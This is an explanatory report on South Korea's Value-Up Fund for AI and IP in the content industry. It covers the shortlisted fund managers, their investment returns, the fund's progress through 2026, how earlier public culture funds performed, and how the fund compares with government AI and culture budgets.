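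The corporation influences what the fund buys mainly by choosing managers and setting their terms. It has had to compete for master fund work itself. The culture and science ministries chose it to run the master fund for the K-Content and Media Strategy Fund after a month-long evaluation, citing its experience with policy funds and its understanding of the content industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Growth Investment Corporation Appointed as Delegated Manager for K-Content Strategic Fund*. In February 2026, it also became one of three firms managing 450 billion won of government money for the National Growth Fund, with the largest share at 210 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Growth Investment, Shinhan, and Woori Selected as Indirect Investment Managers*. It was therefore already working for both of the Value-Up Fund's public sponsors when they published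 the call.

Press reports do not give the corporation's scoring criteria. The investment bankers who spoke to Financial News expected the corporation to consider whether a firm could use AI and IP to make companies more valuable, as well as whether it could raise private money. Not every firm has both abilities. A large buyout firm may have banks that invest in each of its funds but know little about webtoons, while a specialist may know Seoul's studios well but have few contacts at pension funds.

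Fundraising deserves attention because Kona Venture Partners, chosen to run a "new technology" fund under the ministry's Culture Account, gave up the role when it could not raise the private money. Asia Business Daily's *The Motefund Culture Account 'New Technology Fund' Faces 10:1 Competition Rate* reported that ten firms applied to replace it, with the choice due in March, almost a year after Kona's selection. With that many applicants, the fund was short of private investors rather than managers.

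### The three firms on the shortlist

Nautic Investment's strengths are raising money and buyouts, in which a fund takes control of a company, tries to improve it and sells it later. The firm has set up 14 funds, including one of 100 billion won that Korea Growth Investment Corporation and the Korea Fund of Funds backed. It has wound up ten of the 14, all without a loss. It is looking for smaller companies to add to TIME EDUCATION, the education business it owns.

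Midas Private Equity favours structured investments, whose terms give the investor some protection against losses. For example, it bought 33 billion won of convertible bonds when the company be my friends, which runs the fan platform b.stage, took over another company, Dreamus. A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares if the company does well. Otherwise the lender can ask for the money back, though a bankrupt company may be unable to pay. Midas has also invested a total of 70 billion won in beauty, advertising and content. Financial News did not report returns on any of these investments.

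Saehan Venture Capital's record is closest to the fund's stated purpose. It has invested in Scatter Lab, the AI character company; The Black Label, the K-pop agency; be my friends, a fan platform company; and MAKESTAR, which sells K-pop merchandise. Two of the three rivals have put money into or alongside be my friends, which suggests that fairly few K-culture companies can absorb large investments.

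The choice of manager could matter more than the fund's loose rules on AI. Nautic might buy control of two or three established companies, Midas might lend to companies making acquisitions, and Saehan might take minority stakes in younger companies. None of the deals Financial News named for the three firms financed an individual film or television series. Officials said they wanted the fund to make expensive productions easier to finance, but the firms' records suggest they would invest in platforms, agencies and other companies instead.

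### What Saehan's multiples mean

Financial News reported Saehan's results as multiples on invested capital. A multiple is the cash received from an investment plus the value of any stake still held, divided by the amount invested. A multiple of 1 means the investor broke even, and 3.5 means each won invested became 3.5 won.

The report gave multiples for three of Saehan's investments. The last two columns below assume that each multiple applies to the whole amount invested.

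| Company | Amount invested | Multiple | Implied value | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter Lab | 23.3 billion won | 3.5 | 81.6 billion won | 58.3 billion won |
| The Black Label | 42.5 billion won | 3.2 | 136 billion won | 93.5 billion won |
| Krafton | 2 billion won | 72.7 | 145.4 billion won | 143.4 billion won |

Venture returns can depend heavily on one company. In 2008, Saehan invested just 2 billion won in Krafton, the games company behind PUBG: Battlegrounds, but the implied gain is almost as large as the gains on the other two companies combined.

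A multiple doesn't reflect how long an investment was held. Saehan invested in Scatter Lab in 2021. If it had held both that stake and its Krafton stake until 2026, the Scatter Lab investment would have grown by about 28 percent a year and the Krafton investment by about 27 percent, even though Krafton's multiple is more than 20 times Scatter Lab's. Saehan may have sold earlier, and its annual returns would then be higher.

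Part of a multiple may also come from estimated gains on stakes that haven't been sold. Financial News reported that Saehan had sold stakes for cash, but did not say how much of its gains were cash and how much were estimates. Saehan put more money into The Black Label in May 2026, so it still owns part of the agency. If some of the 3.2 multiple is an estimate based on what investors recently paid for shares, it could fall before Saehan sells.

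These successes show that Saehan could find promising companies in AI, games and K-pop and persuade them to take its money. The Black Label investment is especially relevant because, at 42.5 billion won, it was nearly as large as the state's whole contribution to the AI and IP part. Investments of 2 billion won alone would have been weaker evidence that Saehan could handle a fund this large.

But you can't tell much about a firm's overall results from three winners. Suppose a fund puts 10 billion won into each of ten companies. One returns 3.5 times the money and the other nine each return half. The fund gets back 80 billion of its 100 billion won, a loss of 20 percent before fees, and can still advertise the 3.5-fold return. The culture ministry's older funds probably had hits too, despite the losses 최 reported.

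Nautic's record is more informative in one respect, because it covers whole funds, including their bad investments, but it is also vaguer. A fund that only returned its investors' money after eight years would count as having made no loss, and the four funds still running could contain the investments Nautic has found hardest to sell. To compare the firms fairly, the corporation would need dated, after-fee returns for every fund each has run. Saehan looks like the best fit for the purpose on the published evidence, but nobody outside the process can tell whether it would earn the highest returns.

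### Where the fund stood in December 2026

Once chosen, a manager still has to create the fund. It must first collect letters of commitment, in which investors promise specific sums. The investors then agree on the fund's articles, and the manager registers it. At that point the fund has "closed", meaning it has finished raising money and can start to invest.

| Step | Planned date | Public record as of 5 December 2026 |
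|---|---|---|
| Call for managers | 22 July | Published |
| Deadline for proposals | 12 August | Passed |
| Shortlist for the AI and IP part | None given | Three firms, reported 3 September |
| Shortlist for the content innovation part | None given | No report |
| Choice of both managers | September | No report |
| At least 70 billion won of private money | None given | No report |
| Formal closing | None given | No report |
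| First investment | None given | No report |

The corporation may have fallen behind schedule, or it may have told the winners without attracting much press attention. The lack of news is still a little surprising, because when the regulator and the Korea Development Bank chose seven managers for another National Growth Fund scheme in October, the press published their names the same day (박, 2026, *8800억원 초장기 기술펀드 '시동'···한화투자증권 등 7곳 낙점*). That scheme is more newsworthy, though, since it will back technology companies for up to 16 years and, at 880 billion won, is almost six times the planned size of the Value-Up Fund.

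Even if the corporation picked both managers on time, the fund not having closed would not yet be a bad sign. In an earlier Culture Account round, the managers of 14 newly selected funds had three months to raise the rest of their money, according to Asia Business Daily. If the corporation chose the managers at the end of September, the same deadline would fall at the end of December. The National Growth Fund's managers have often taken longer, roughly four and a half to six months. At that pace, the Value-Up Fund would close in February or March 2027, or later if the corporation chose its managers late.

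The culture ministry asked for money for a second Value-Up Fund in its 2027 budget before it had results from the first. If the National Assembly approves the money, the losing firms may get another chance. In the National Growth Fund, Dominus Equity Partners and Korea Investment Partners lost in the first round, moved to the category for medium-sized funds and won in July, according to 이데일리's *국민성장펀드 2차 GP 확정…5000억 스케일업펀드 스틱 품으로* (2026).

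### How the National Growth Fund's other funds did

The programme's blind funds had raised 7.18 trillion won by the end of November 2026, against a target of 3.8 trillion for the year. Some of the funds had already begun investing, 이데일리 reported. The total covers only the blind funds, whereas the National Growth Fund had approved at least 32 trillion won across all its forms of support, 박 also reported.

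Neither figure is evidence that the Value-Up Fund has raised any money. Coverage of the 7.18 trillion won does not mention the fund, and the total probably excludes it, since it is a ministry fund to which the programme contributes. Including its full planned size of 150 billion won would change the total by only about 2 percent.

Fundraising by the programme's managers shows how quickly private money can follow public money when investors like the purpose. *국민성장펀드 GP 펀드레이징 ‘막바지’…대형·중소형 PEF 연내 결성 속속* (안, 2026), a Herald Business report, described four funds that had closed or were about to close.

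| Manager | Chosen | Closing in 2026 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daishin Private Equity | May | 2 November | 400 billion won |
| Well to See Investment | May | 20 November | 600 billion won |
| STIC Investments | July | Due 30 November | 1 trillion won |
| Paratus Investment | May | Due by end of November | About 200 billion won |

STIC was chosen to run a 500 billion won fund and raised 1 trillion won. Only a quarter of that came from the Korea Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of Korea, the two state lenders that committed first. The equivalent share for Paratus was about a third. By that measure, the AI and IP part of the Value-Up Fund has an easier task, because the state is supplying half of the money.

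Investors' motives may matter more than the ratio. High interest rates and slow sales of older investments made it hard for Korean private equity firms to raise money in 2026. The National Growth Fund's managers still did well, 안 reported, partly because the five big financial groups wanted to support government policy and lend or invest more in productive businesses. The Value-Up Fund also includes money from the programme, so a bank might support it for the same reasons. But Well to See, for instance, plans to seek deals in defence, AI, power and semiconductors, where a bank may already have customers and can often lend against factories, while a K-pop agency has little to offer a lender besides contracts and rights.

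Managers of the Korea Fund of Funds, the traditional source of public money for culture, and managers of the National Growth Fund were already having different experiences raising matching capital in June, according to 이데일리. The Value-Up Fund combines the National Growth Fund's backing with the ministry's subject matter. How fast its managers can raise 70 billion won will largely depend on which of the two matters more to banks.

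Not every fund linked to the programme has met its target. In October, the second National Growth Fund for ordinary savers raised 519.8 billion of its 600 billion won target in ten business days, while the first had sold out in five, according to *2차 국민참여성장펀드 완판 실패...목표액 86.6% 판매 그쳐* (안, 2026), a report for the news site Newsway. 안 attributed the shortfall to a weak share market, which had made savers more cautious within a few months, even though the fund carried the state's name.

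## Have Korea's earlier public funds for culture worked?

South Korea's culture ministry has seeded investment funds since 2006. One of them returned 13 times the state's investment, but most kinds of culture fund that closed in recent years made losses. It is harder to tell how many of the companies the funds backed would have found investors anyway.

### The Culture Account and the film account

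The state first supported culture through special public funds, including one for cultural industries and one for film. Some of these funds later began to lend and invest. In their legal study of the funds, *문화콘텐츠관련 기금의 현황과 법적 과제*, 최병규 and 한정미 (2007) noted growing doubts about whether lending and investing suited the funds' purpose, and calls for the state to evaluate the results.

The culture ministry managed the cultural industries fund before handing it to Korea Venture Investment, a state company linked to the small business ministry, according to 심. Korea Venture Investment has run the Korea Fund of Funds since 2005. The culture ministry now pays into the Culture Account, and Korea Venture Investment picks private managers, who raise matching capital and then buy shares in companies or finance single projects. A separate account for films works the same way.

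By October 2023, funds under the Culture Account had invested 3.2 trillion won in 5,168 projects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *K-Content Fund Increased by 100 Billion Won, Focused on IP Acquisition*. The average was about 619 million won ($445,000) per project.

The ministry sets a target for new funds every year. The Asia Business Daily's *Content is the Future... 700 Billion Won 'K-Content Fund' Established* called the 2024 target the largest ever. The newspaper reported that the 2025 target was 13.7 percent lower. The 2026 target was a new record, at 731.8 billion won.

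| Year | Public money | Private money sought | Total target | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 395 billion won | 300 billion won | 695 billion won | 57% |
| 2025 | 339.8 billion won | 259.8 billion won | 599.6 billion won | 57% |
| 2026 | 439 billion won | 292.8 billion won | 731.8 billion won | 60% |

The new record is due entirely to an increase in public money, since the ministry sought slightly less from private investors in 2026 than in 2024.

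The Culture Account's share of the 2026 target is 650 billion won, according to Star News Korea (2026). Funds for IP and for exports are due to get 200 billion each, culture technology 100 billion, and young companies 75 billion. The remaining 75 billion is for mergers and for buying stakes from earlier investors. The film account's target is 81.8 billion won, most of it for a general film fund.

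The ministry also gave private investors better terms in 2026, so the state takes more of any losses and keeps less of any gains. It raised the first-loss cover from 15 to 20 percent and two other incentives from 30 to 40 percent. One of these incentives gives private investors some of the state's profit above an agreed level. The other is a call option, which normally lets them buy part of the state's stake at a price set in advance. They would use it only if the fund had done well.

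### Were the earlier funds too small?

Officials justified the Value-Up Fund by arguing that most earlier funds held about 50 billion won. The published figures broadly support this, although the ministry usually announces a total for each category, which several managers may share. In 2023, for example, it expected to raise 175 billion won for IP. No single fund under the Culture Account had yet reached 120 billion, so that money must have been split between funds. Film funds are often far smaller than 50 billion. The 2026 targets are 13.4 billion won for medium-budget films and 11.7 billion for animation.

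The main exception is the fund that the ministry formed with the games company Nexon in June 2026. *S. Korea, Nexon launch record 120 billion won IP fund* (Kim, 2026) reports that the 120 billion won fund is the largest ever under the Culture Account and the first games fund above 100 billion won. It is larger than either part of the Value-Up Fund and four fifths the size of the whole.

The Nexon fund will make small first investments in new game developers and larger ones in those that show promise. It can also invest in stories and other IP that could sell abroad. Its manager, Kona Venture Partners, gave up an earlier culture fund because it could not raise the private money. This time Nexon supplied 49 percent of the total. Nexon has a reason to invest that a bank lacks, because it may learn early about studios whose games it could later publish. That also makes it more likely that Nexon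 would have backed some of these studios without the state.

A fund's size limits how much it can sensibly invest in one company. If a manager invests at most a tenth of the fund in any company, a 50 billion won fund can offer 5 billion won and a 100 billion won fund can offer 10 billion. Jinwoo Kim, who runs the music company RBW, estimated that a new idol group needs about 10 billion won over three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Risienne Shines After Two Years... Small Agencies Lack the Funds to Survive*. Under that limit, the AI and IP part could finance one such group, which a typical older fund could not do. Neither could compete with Netflix, which 심 estimates invests 500 billion to 600 billion won a year in Korea.

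Besides size, another obstacle was that the Korea Fund of Funds may invest only in small and venture companies. Even a larger fund could not back a major drama studio under that rule, so the government created another scheme to get around it.

### The K-Content and Media Strategy Fund

The closest precedent for the Value-Up Fund is the K-Content and Media Strategy Fund, which the government announced in March 2024. Like the Value-Up Fund, it was meant to finance expensive productions and help Korean companies keep their intellectual property, and it depended on private money. Korea Growth Investment Corporation runs the master fund for both. The plan was to raise 600 billion won in 2024 and 1.02 trillion won by 2028.

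The first 200 billion won was for the master fund. The science ministry would pay 35 billion, the culture ministry 45 billion and private content companies 120 billion, according to 비즈한국's *1 Trillion Won K-Content and Media Strategic Fund*. Private investors would add 400 billion won to the master fund's sub-funds. The state would have supplied 80 billion of the 600 billion won, or 13 percent, compared with 53 percent of the Value-Up Fund.

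The government had planned to complete the master fund by June 2024, but its partners did not sign an agreement until 2 October. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens K-Content Industry Competitiveness with Strategic Fund* lists the partners, including two state-owned banks, three telecoms companies, the broadcaster KBS, and the entertainment groups CJ ENM and JoongAng.

By 22 November, the partners had agreed to the 200 billion won for the master fund, subject to approval by their boards, and nobody had begun to raise the other 400 billion. Even the 200 billion looked uncertain, because the eight partners had promised only around 10 billion won each, according to The Asia Business Daily, which brings the total to about 160 billion with the ministries' money.

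A science ministry official blamed high interest rates, a weak economy and the uncertainty of investing in content. The culture ministry told 비즈한국 that company approvals had taken longer than expected. It denied any setback in raising the 400 billion won, saying the fundraising had not properly started.

Hwang Geun, a media professor at Sunmoon University, doubted that the partners had a business reason to join. He told 비즈한국 that telecoms companies invested little in content and that the banks were following government policy. The Value-Up Fund could face the same problem if banks invest mainly to please the government, because they might lose interest when the policy changes.

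The scheme continued on a smaller scale. In May 2026, Asia Business Daily reported that the culture ministry would create a 259 billion won Strategy Fund, less than half the amount promised for 2024 alone. Two months later, officials complained that most culture funds held only around 50 billion won, and they included the scheme in that criticism. Its funds were apparently no larger than usual, although it was designed to finance large productions.

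One of the partners has since run into serious trouble. JoongAng's studio SLL, which made the hits *The World of the Married* and *Itaewon Class*, planned in 2022 to invest 3 trillion won in content over three years. By July 2026, JoongAng's holding company and its broadcaster JTBC had sought court rehabilitation, a procedure for companies that cannot pay their debts. *‘닥치고 투자’에… 일그러진 K디즈니 꿈* (이, 2026), part of a series on overheating in Korean content, linked the group's troubles to overinvestment. The group had meant to invest 20 times the planned size of the Value-Up Fund, so its troubles did not start with a shortage of money.

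### Did the funds make money?

The answer depends heavily on the years chosen. At a parliamentary audit in October 2025, a lawmaker, Jeong, told the culture minister, Choi Hwi-young (Chae in some English reports), that funds wound up over the previous five years had lost 8 percent on average. Funds for global content had done worst, losing 16 percent, The Asia Business Daily reported. Choi replied that adding one more year, to cover 2019 to 2024, turned the average into a gain of about 7 percent, according to the newspaper's *Culture Committee Audit Sparks Debate Over K-Content Fund Returns* (2025).

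Both figures could be right. If the funds that closed each year were equal in size, the extra year would need a return of about 82 percent to move the average that far. One or two exceptional funds could produce that return, but then the 7 percent figure would be a poor guide to how a typical fund performed.

The most successful fund under the Culture Account was one such exception. The ministry put 20 billion won into the 50 billion won fund in 2008, and the fund's manager invested in Bluehole Studio, the games company that became Krafton. The state got back 262.2 billion won, or 13.1 times its money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *13.1x Returns from K-Content Fund by Ministry of Culture*.

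That report put the cumulative multiple for the ministry's funds at 1.54. Over eight years, that would be about 5.5 percent a year, a respectable return for a public programme. But the Krafton fund may account for much of that return. If the state had invested a total of 1 trillion won in the funds behind the 1.54 figure, the Krafton fund alone would have produced 45 percent of the gain.

Results by category are less encouraging. KoreaTechDesk, citing an analysis of ministry and National Assembly Budget Office data by the newspaper Money Today, reported that nine types of culture and film fund lost money between 2019 and 2023. Early-stage production funds lost 9.6 percent, and performing arts funds, the best of the nine, lost 0.9 percent. In the later Budget Office figures reported by 최, which cover funds that closed between 2022 and 2026, games was one of only two fields to make a profit.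 The evidence suggests that a typical Korean culture fund outside games loses a modest amount of money.

Wider benefits to the economy might justify such losses for the state, but not for private investors. One venture capital executive quoted by KoreaTechDesk had avoided cultural projects since losing everything on a drama.

### Why did so much money go uninvested?

Money Today also found that managers had been slow to invest. Funds formed between 2022 and May 2025 had invested only 1.03 trillion of their 2.747 trillion won. After management costs, 1.44 trillion won was left.

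Choi answered that managers have four years to invest the money, and the arithmetic supports him. Funds formed at an even rate over those 41 months would have been about 20 months old on average in May 2025. At a steady pace, they would have invested about 43 percent of what they had to invest by then, and the actual share, excluding management costs, was 42 percent.

Culture funds look worse when compared with other venture funds. In 2023, more than 35 percent of their money was uninvested, against 17.4 percent across Korea's venture market. Fund managers blamed poor returns and strict rules. For instance, a film that did well in Korea but earned less than 20 percent of its revenue abroad might not qualify for a global content fund.

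In 2025, the ministry dropped a requirement that film funds invest 25 percent of their money within a year of forming. Managers can now wait for better films, but they also have less reason to invest quickly when producers are short of cash.

Several managers gave up their funds in 2023 and 2024 before making any investments because they could not find matching capital. Managers chosen for several funds may have to raise a lot of money at once. Ilshin Venture Investment, chosen for three of the ministry's funds in 2026, had to raise at least 52.7 billion won, according to *"Military-Affiliated" Investment Firm Ilshin Venture Capital Expands Its Reach* (Won, 2026).

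### Did public money add investment?

To find out, researchers could compare companies that received money from a fund with similar companies that narrowly missed out. If both groups raised about the same amount in total, the public money would have replaced private money. None of the figures that ministers and lawmakers cite comes from such a comparison.

The industry's growth doesn't show whether the funds worked either. Content companies' revenue rose from 57.3 trillion won in 2005 to 137.4 trillion in 2021, according to Jinkook Lee of the Korea Development Institute, a state think tank. The Culture Account's funds invested an average of less than 200 billion won a year, too little to explain much of that growth.

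Some signs suggest that the funds reached companies with few alternatives. Of the companies they had backed by October 2023, 52.1 percent were less than three years old. In a report on why banks turn content companies away, Edaily noted that a hit drama can earn tens of billions of won without a factory or building. The Korea Creative Content Agency estimated that companies that raised none of the money they needed in 2024 were short at least 1.63 trillion won, or 2.34 trillion including those that raised only part of it.

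However, in May 2025 the funds had nearly as much uninvested money as the lower estimate of that shortage. Managers have to hold some money back for later deals, and some of the companies may have been poor investments. Even so, the funds' rules and the managers' caution, along with any shortage of capital, seem to have kept money from companies that wanted it.

The annual targets suggest that additional public money attracts less private money than before. Between 2025 and 2026, the ministry raised its own contribution by 99 billion won but asked private investors for only 33 billion more. Each extra public won would therefore bring in a third of a private won, compared with an average of about three quarters in 2025. Actual fundraising could exceed or fall short of these targets.

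Another possible test is whether funded companies survive. The ministry's 52.1 percent figure doesn't show how many stayed in business, because it measures companies' age. Survival rates are generally low, at least in music. Jeongseop Kim, a professor at Sungshin Women's University, studied 1,182 idol groups that debuted between 1996 and 2025 and found that only 55 percent were still active after three years and about 18 percent after ten. A fund could therefore lose most of the groups it backed within ten years even if it chose as well as the rest of the industry.

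### The criticisms made in 2026

Sim's report for the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, appeared ten days before the ministry announced the Value-Up Fund. It describes a cycle in which Korean companies make many small investments, fail to build valuable IP of their own, and so never earn enough to make larger investments. Foreign money fills the gap. Netflix typically pays a Korean producer's costs and a margin but keeps the rights to later income, as it did with *Squid Game*.

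심 also criticizes how companies produce their work. Apart from games, Korean content has no equivalent of Hollywood, where studios and specialist suppliers work close together and share costs. The four largest K-pop agencies are in different parts of Seoul, and film production is scattered between Seoul, Paju and Busan. Small producers try to do everything themselves, from development to marketing.

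In the report, 심 is most critical of the Korea Fund of Funds, which 심 thinks has outlived its usefulness. 심 repeats the complaint that moving culture money to Korea Venture Investment led to inexpert decisions and poor returns, but does not compare those returns with the ones before the move. The account's greatest success, its investment in Krafton, came after the move.

심 proposes replacing the Culture Account with a specialised global fund that invests alongside foreign sovereign wealth funds. Until content becomes more profitable, the state would pay a larger share and let managers also invest outside culture. Investing outside culture might improve returns, but it would leave less money for the companies the fund was meant to help. 심 also wants fewer restrictions on investment by conglomerates, which would suit the federation's members.

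Other critics worried about who gets the money. *K콘텐츠도 자본 쏠림 가속…"100억 클럽, 메가 IP만 남았다"* (김, 2026) reported that investors at a June industry forum co-hosted by the ministry described capital gathering around the biggest IP. In July, *K콘텐츠 펀드 7318억의 명암...역대 최대 콘텐츠 펀드의 역설* (김, 2026) contrasted the record 731.8 billion won target with the industry's slow sales growth.

The girl group RESCENE shows how hard it can be for a small music company to wait for a hit. The group's song "Love Attack" came out in August 2024 and topped a Korean streaming chart almost two years later. By then its agency, The Muse Entertainment, had made an annual operating loss of about 5.6 billion won, and losses had reduced its capital. In 2023, large music companies spent an average of 43.1 billion won on production, 29 times as much as small ones, so they could more easily afford to wait.

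Some critics would rather raise money from the public. Musicow sells securities that pay a share of a song's royalties, and in July 2026 it agreed with Shinhan to set up a 40 billion won music fund. But trading rights to old songs pays for new ones only if the sellers put the proceeds into production.

Apart from Choi's defence at the audit, the ministry has mostly responded by changing the funds' terms. It has eased investment restrictions and planned larger individual IP funds so that managers can keep supporting the same company. The 2026 money for mergers and for buying existing stakes meets a request the industry made in October 2023. Such purchases let early investors cash out without waiting for a company to list its shares. The ministry's Kim Kyung-hwa described public finance as a way to prime the pump for private investment.

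### Would a larger fund cure these faults?

A larger fund can make larger investments, which could help a producer pay for a series itself and license it to Netflix while keeping the rights to sequels and merchandise. But this helps only if the fund's manager wants to finance productions, and the shortlisted firms' records make that doubtful.

Larger funds would not by themselves improve returns. A manager who chooses badly can lose twice as much with twice the money, and the losses by category do not show that small funds did worse than large ones. The successful investment in Krafton came from a 50 billion won fund.

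A larger fund is also harder to fill. The Nexon fund succeeded because one rich company wanted to invest in its own field, while the Strategy Fund fell short with a broader group of investors who had less reason to join. The Value-Up Fund needs much less private money than the Strategy Fund did, but so far no investor like Nexon has come forward publicly.

Small producers could even end up worse off if larger funds replaced the existing ones. A manager with 100 billion won and a small staff has good reason to prefer ten investments of 10 billion won to a hundred of 1 billion, since each one takes time to check and supervise. An agency that needs 1.5 billion won for its next album would probably have a better chance of getting it from an ordinary Culture Account fund.

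## How much does the fund add to other public spending on AI and culture?

The Value-Up Fund is a small addition to what South Korea spends on culture and a tiny one to what it spends on AI. Its 80 billion won of public money equals 0.8 percent of the culture ministry's 2027 budget and 1.7 percent of the 4.7 trillion won the government proposed to spend that year on a frontier AI model, one that can compete with the best in the world.

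Even those percentages overstate the fund's relative size, because they compare several years of investment with one year's budget. If the managers had four years to invest, as the ministry's older funds did, they would invest about 20 billion won of public money a year, or 0.2 percent of the ministry's 2027 budget. The private investors' 70 billion won would add 17.5 billion won a year.

The Value-Up Fund's full 150 billion won would cover the net production cost of fewer than nine films like Yeon Sang-ho's *The Swarm* (2026). Funds run by Ilshin Venture Investment put 6.7 billion won into that film, which Won reported was 39 percent of its net production cost, so the full cost was about 17 billion won.

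### Which 2027 figures have passed?

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's September proposal and added 10.3 trillion, raising total spending from 820.9 trillion won to 825 trillion, according to 조 (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. Individual figures from the proposal may therefore have changed.

The culture ministry's total budget ended at 9.6307 trillion won, up 22.6 percent from 2026 (김, 2026, *청년엔 문화패스, 지방엔 호텔 지원…문체부 내년 예산 22.6%↑*). That was only 3.8 billion won less than the proposal described in *문체부 예산 9조원 돌파…'글로벌 프론티어 게임' 제작 신설* (문, 2026).

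Some parts of the total changed more. The content budget, which covers games, music, film and similar industries, grew by 52.6 billion won between the proposal and the final version, slightly more than the ministry's whole contribution to the Value-Up Fund. The Youth Culture Pass, an allowance for people aged 19 to 34, got 685.5 billion won, down from the 792.5 billion the ministry had asked for, according to *Young people, artists to gain most as culture budget tops W9tr* (Park, 2026). That cut of 107 billion won was larger than all the public money in the Value-Up Fund.

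| Item in the 2027 budget | Amount | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Culture ministry, total | 9.63 trillion won | Passed |
| Content industries (part of the total) | 1.82 trillion won | Passed |
| Payments into content funds (part of content) | 579.5 billion won | Passed |
| Culture technology | 240.6 billion won | Proposed, no final figure reported |
| Second Value-Up Fund (part of culture technology) | 60 billion won | Proposed, no final figure reported |
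| Frontier AI model | 4.7 trillion won | Proposed, no final figure reported |
| Government research and development in AI | 4.0 trillion won | Passed |

The last figure comes from *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026). Adding it to the others could count some money twice, since research money can also appear in a ministry's own AI budget. The 60 billion won for a second Value-Up Fund may be part of the 579.5 billion won for content funds. The ministry said in September that the new fund's size would depend partly on plans for its Culture Account.

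### What the culture technology money buys

Nearly three quarters of the proposed 240.6 billion won, or 177.4 billion, is for research and development. The largest new project would receive 25 billion won to develop AI direction, fast transmission and high-resolution sound, so that people in a theatre feel they are at a concert or match elsewhere. The ministry wants companies to be selling the results by 2030. Museum technology would get 6.2 billion won, and 3.1 billion would go to tools that check the source of AI training data and determine what existing works contributed to an AI product, Financial News reported.

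This spending pays for technology that content companies may use later, while the Value-Up Fund buys stakes in companies now. Excluding the second Value-Up Fund, the culture technology plan comes to 180.6 billion won, more than twice the public money in the first fund. The ministry would spend it in one year.

### The much larger budget for a Korean AI model

The frontier AI project costs far more because it needs so much computing power. The science ministry planned to spend 3.85 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation AI chips and 800 billion won on training data, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). The chip budget works out at 385 million won per chip, including any equipment or facilities it covers. At that price, the Value-Up Fund's public money would buy about 208 chips.

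Companies will compete for the frontier AI money. Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, reported that the contest would not be limited to the finalists of an existing programme, in which LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage were competing. A webtoon studio probably could not enter, but it might later use the winning model.

Estimates of the government's total AI spending depend on what they include. In his November budget speech, President Lee Jae Myung proposed 21.3 trillion won for AI, semiconductors and data centres, not including the frontier project, according to *South Korea will nearly double AI spending to $16B* (Stan, 2026). 서 put the science ministry's AI budget at 9.42 trillion won, or 57 percent of the government's total AI budget, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion. The Value-Up Fund's public money is less than half a percent of either total.

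The science ministry proposed 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone", which would give the public access to chatbots and AI agents built on Korean models. The ministry expects the service to handle 10 million users a day. This smaller item may matter more to a studio with little money, because its writers could presumably use the service without having to find an investor.

### Why a small studio might need a grant

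A grant can pay for work that an investor would expect to lose money on. Suppose a three-person studio needs 200 million won to make a short animated series with AI image tools. It has a 60 percent chance of selling the series for 240 million won, and otherwise earns nothing. The series would bring in 144 million won on average, so an investor would lose an average of 56 million. With a grant, the studio could make the series and keep any income. Its staff would learn how to use the tools, and other producers might learn from the result.

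Small projects are a poor fit for funds even when they are safe. If the studio were certain to sell its series for 240 million won, it would have only 40 million won in profit to split, and checking the studio and drawing up a contract could easily cost as much as the investor's share. A larger company that wants 10 billion won to build a fan platform is a better prospect, because the investor can own shares in a business that may keep growing.

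The Korea Creative Content Agency distributes much of the ministry's production support. Grants can spread money across more recipients than fund investments can. The ministry earlier planned to spend 23.8 billion won on AI content production. If grants averaged 200 million won, a purely illustrative figure, that sum would support 119 projects. A fund making investments of 5 billion to 6 billion won, the average for earlier policy funds, could back only about four companies with it.

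The 2027 budget contains several new items for producers, although most are not specifically for AI. They include 6 billion won for ambitious games and 4.5 billion for medium-budget dramas. The September proposal would also have increased the number of independent games supported through competitions from 130 to 200. The main new AI item in the content budget is 18.1 billion won to build a "foundation" for culture's transition to AI. The name suggests shared facilities or data more than production grants, but news reports of the final budget do not describe what the money will buy. As part of culture technology, the ministry also proposed a separate 3.2 billion won grant programme to help companies sell research results abroad.

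The ministry will put 149.5 billion won more into content funds in 2027 than in 2026, which accounts for 72 percent of the increase in the content budget. The funds' share of that budget will rise from 27 to 32 percent, while the rest of it grows by less than 5 percent. Studios too small to interest a fund manager will therefore benefit less from the record budget than its size suggests.

The state has good reason to prefer funds to grants, because it usually gets most of its money back from a fund. If the Value-Up Fund lost 8 percent, like the older funds in the lawmaker's figures, and all its investors shared the loss in proportion, the state would lose 6.4 billion won of its 80 billion, while 80 billion won in grants would cost the full amount. Comparing the two by the amount paid out therefore makes the fund look more expensive than it is. But the state has to wait years for its money,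 and grants pay for things that investors will not fund.

### Other funds with similar aims

The Export-Import Bank of Korea announced a larger plan in September 2026. It will put 150 billion won into venture capital funds for areas including AI and K-culture, and another 150 billion into private equity funds for high-tech companies expanding abroad, according to 문 (2026), in *수은, 초혁신 성장동력 펀드에 3000억원 출자···"1조2000억원 조성 목표*. The bank hopes other investors will bring the total to 1.2 trillion won. Its contribution to the venture funds alone matches the Value-Up Fund's entire planned size, but AI, content and beauty companies may all compete for that money, and the bank did not say in the announcement how much each would get.

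The culture ministry also has two much smaller AI funds, for tourism and sport. Korea Venture Investment, which runs the Culture Account, will put 10 billion won into the tourism fund, which must reach at least 15.4 billion. The manager must invest at least 60 percent in tourism companies that develop or use AI, according to Won (2026), in *Hancom, a “Flagship Fund” Newcomer, Joins Forces with Vision Ventures*. At the fund's minimum size, that is about 9.2 billion won. The Value-Up Fund is nearly ten times as large as the tourism fund, but its published rules do not set aside any money for AI alone.

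Korea Venture Investment chose Ilshin in July to manage the sports fund and will provide 7 billion won toward a total of at least 10 billion won. Ilshin is supposed to look mainly for sports businesses that use AI and other technology.

| Programme | State money | Planned total | Progress reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-Up Fund | 80 billion won | 150 billion won | Three firms shortlisted for the larger part |
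| Export-Import Bank's venture and private equity funds | 300 billion won | 1.2 trillion won | Plan announced in September |
| Tourism AI fund | 10 billion won | 15.4 billion won | Four bids by July |
| Sports AI fund | 7 billion won | 10 billion won | Manager chosen in July |

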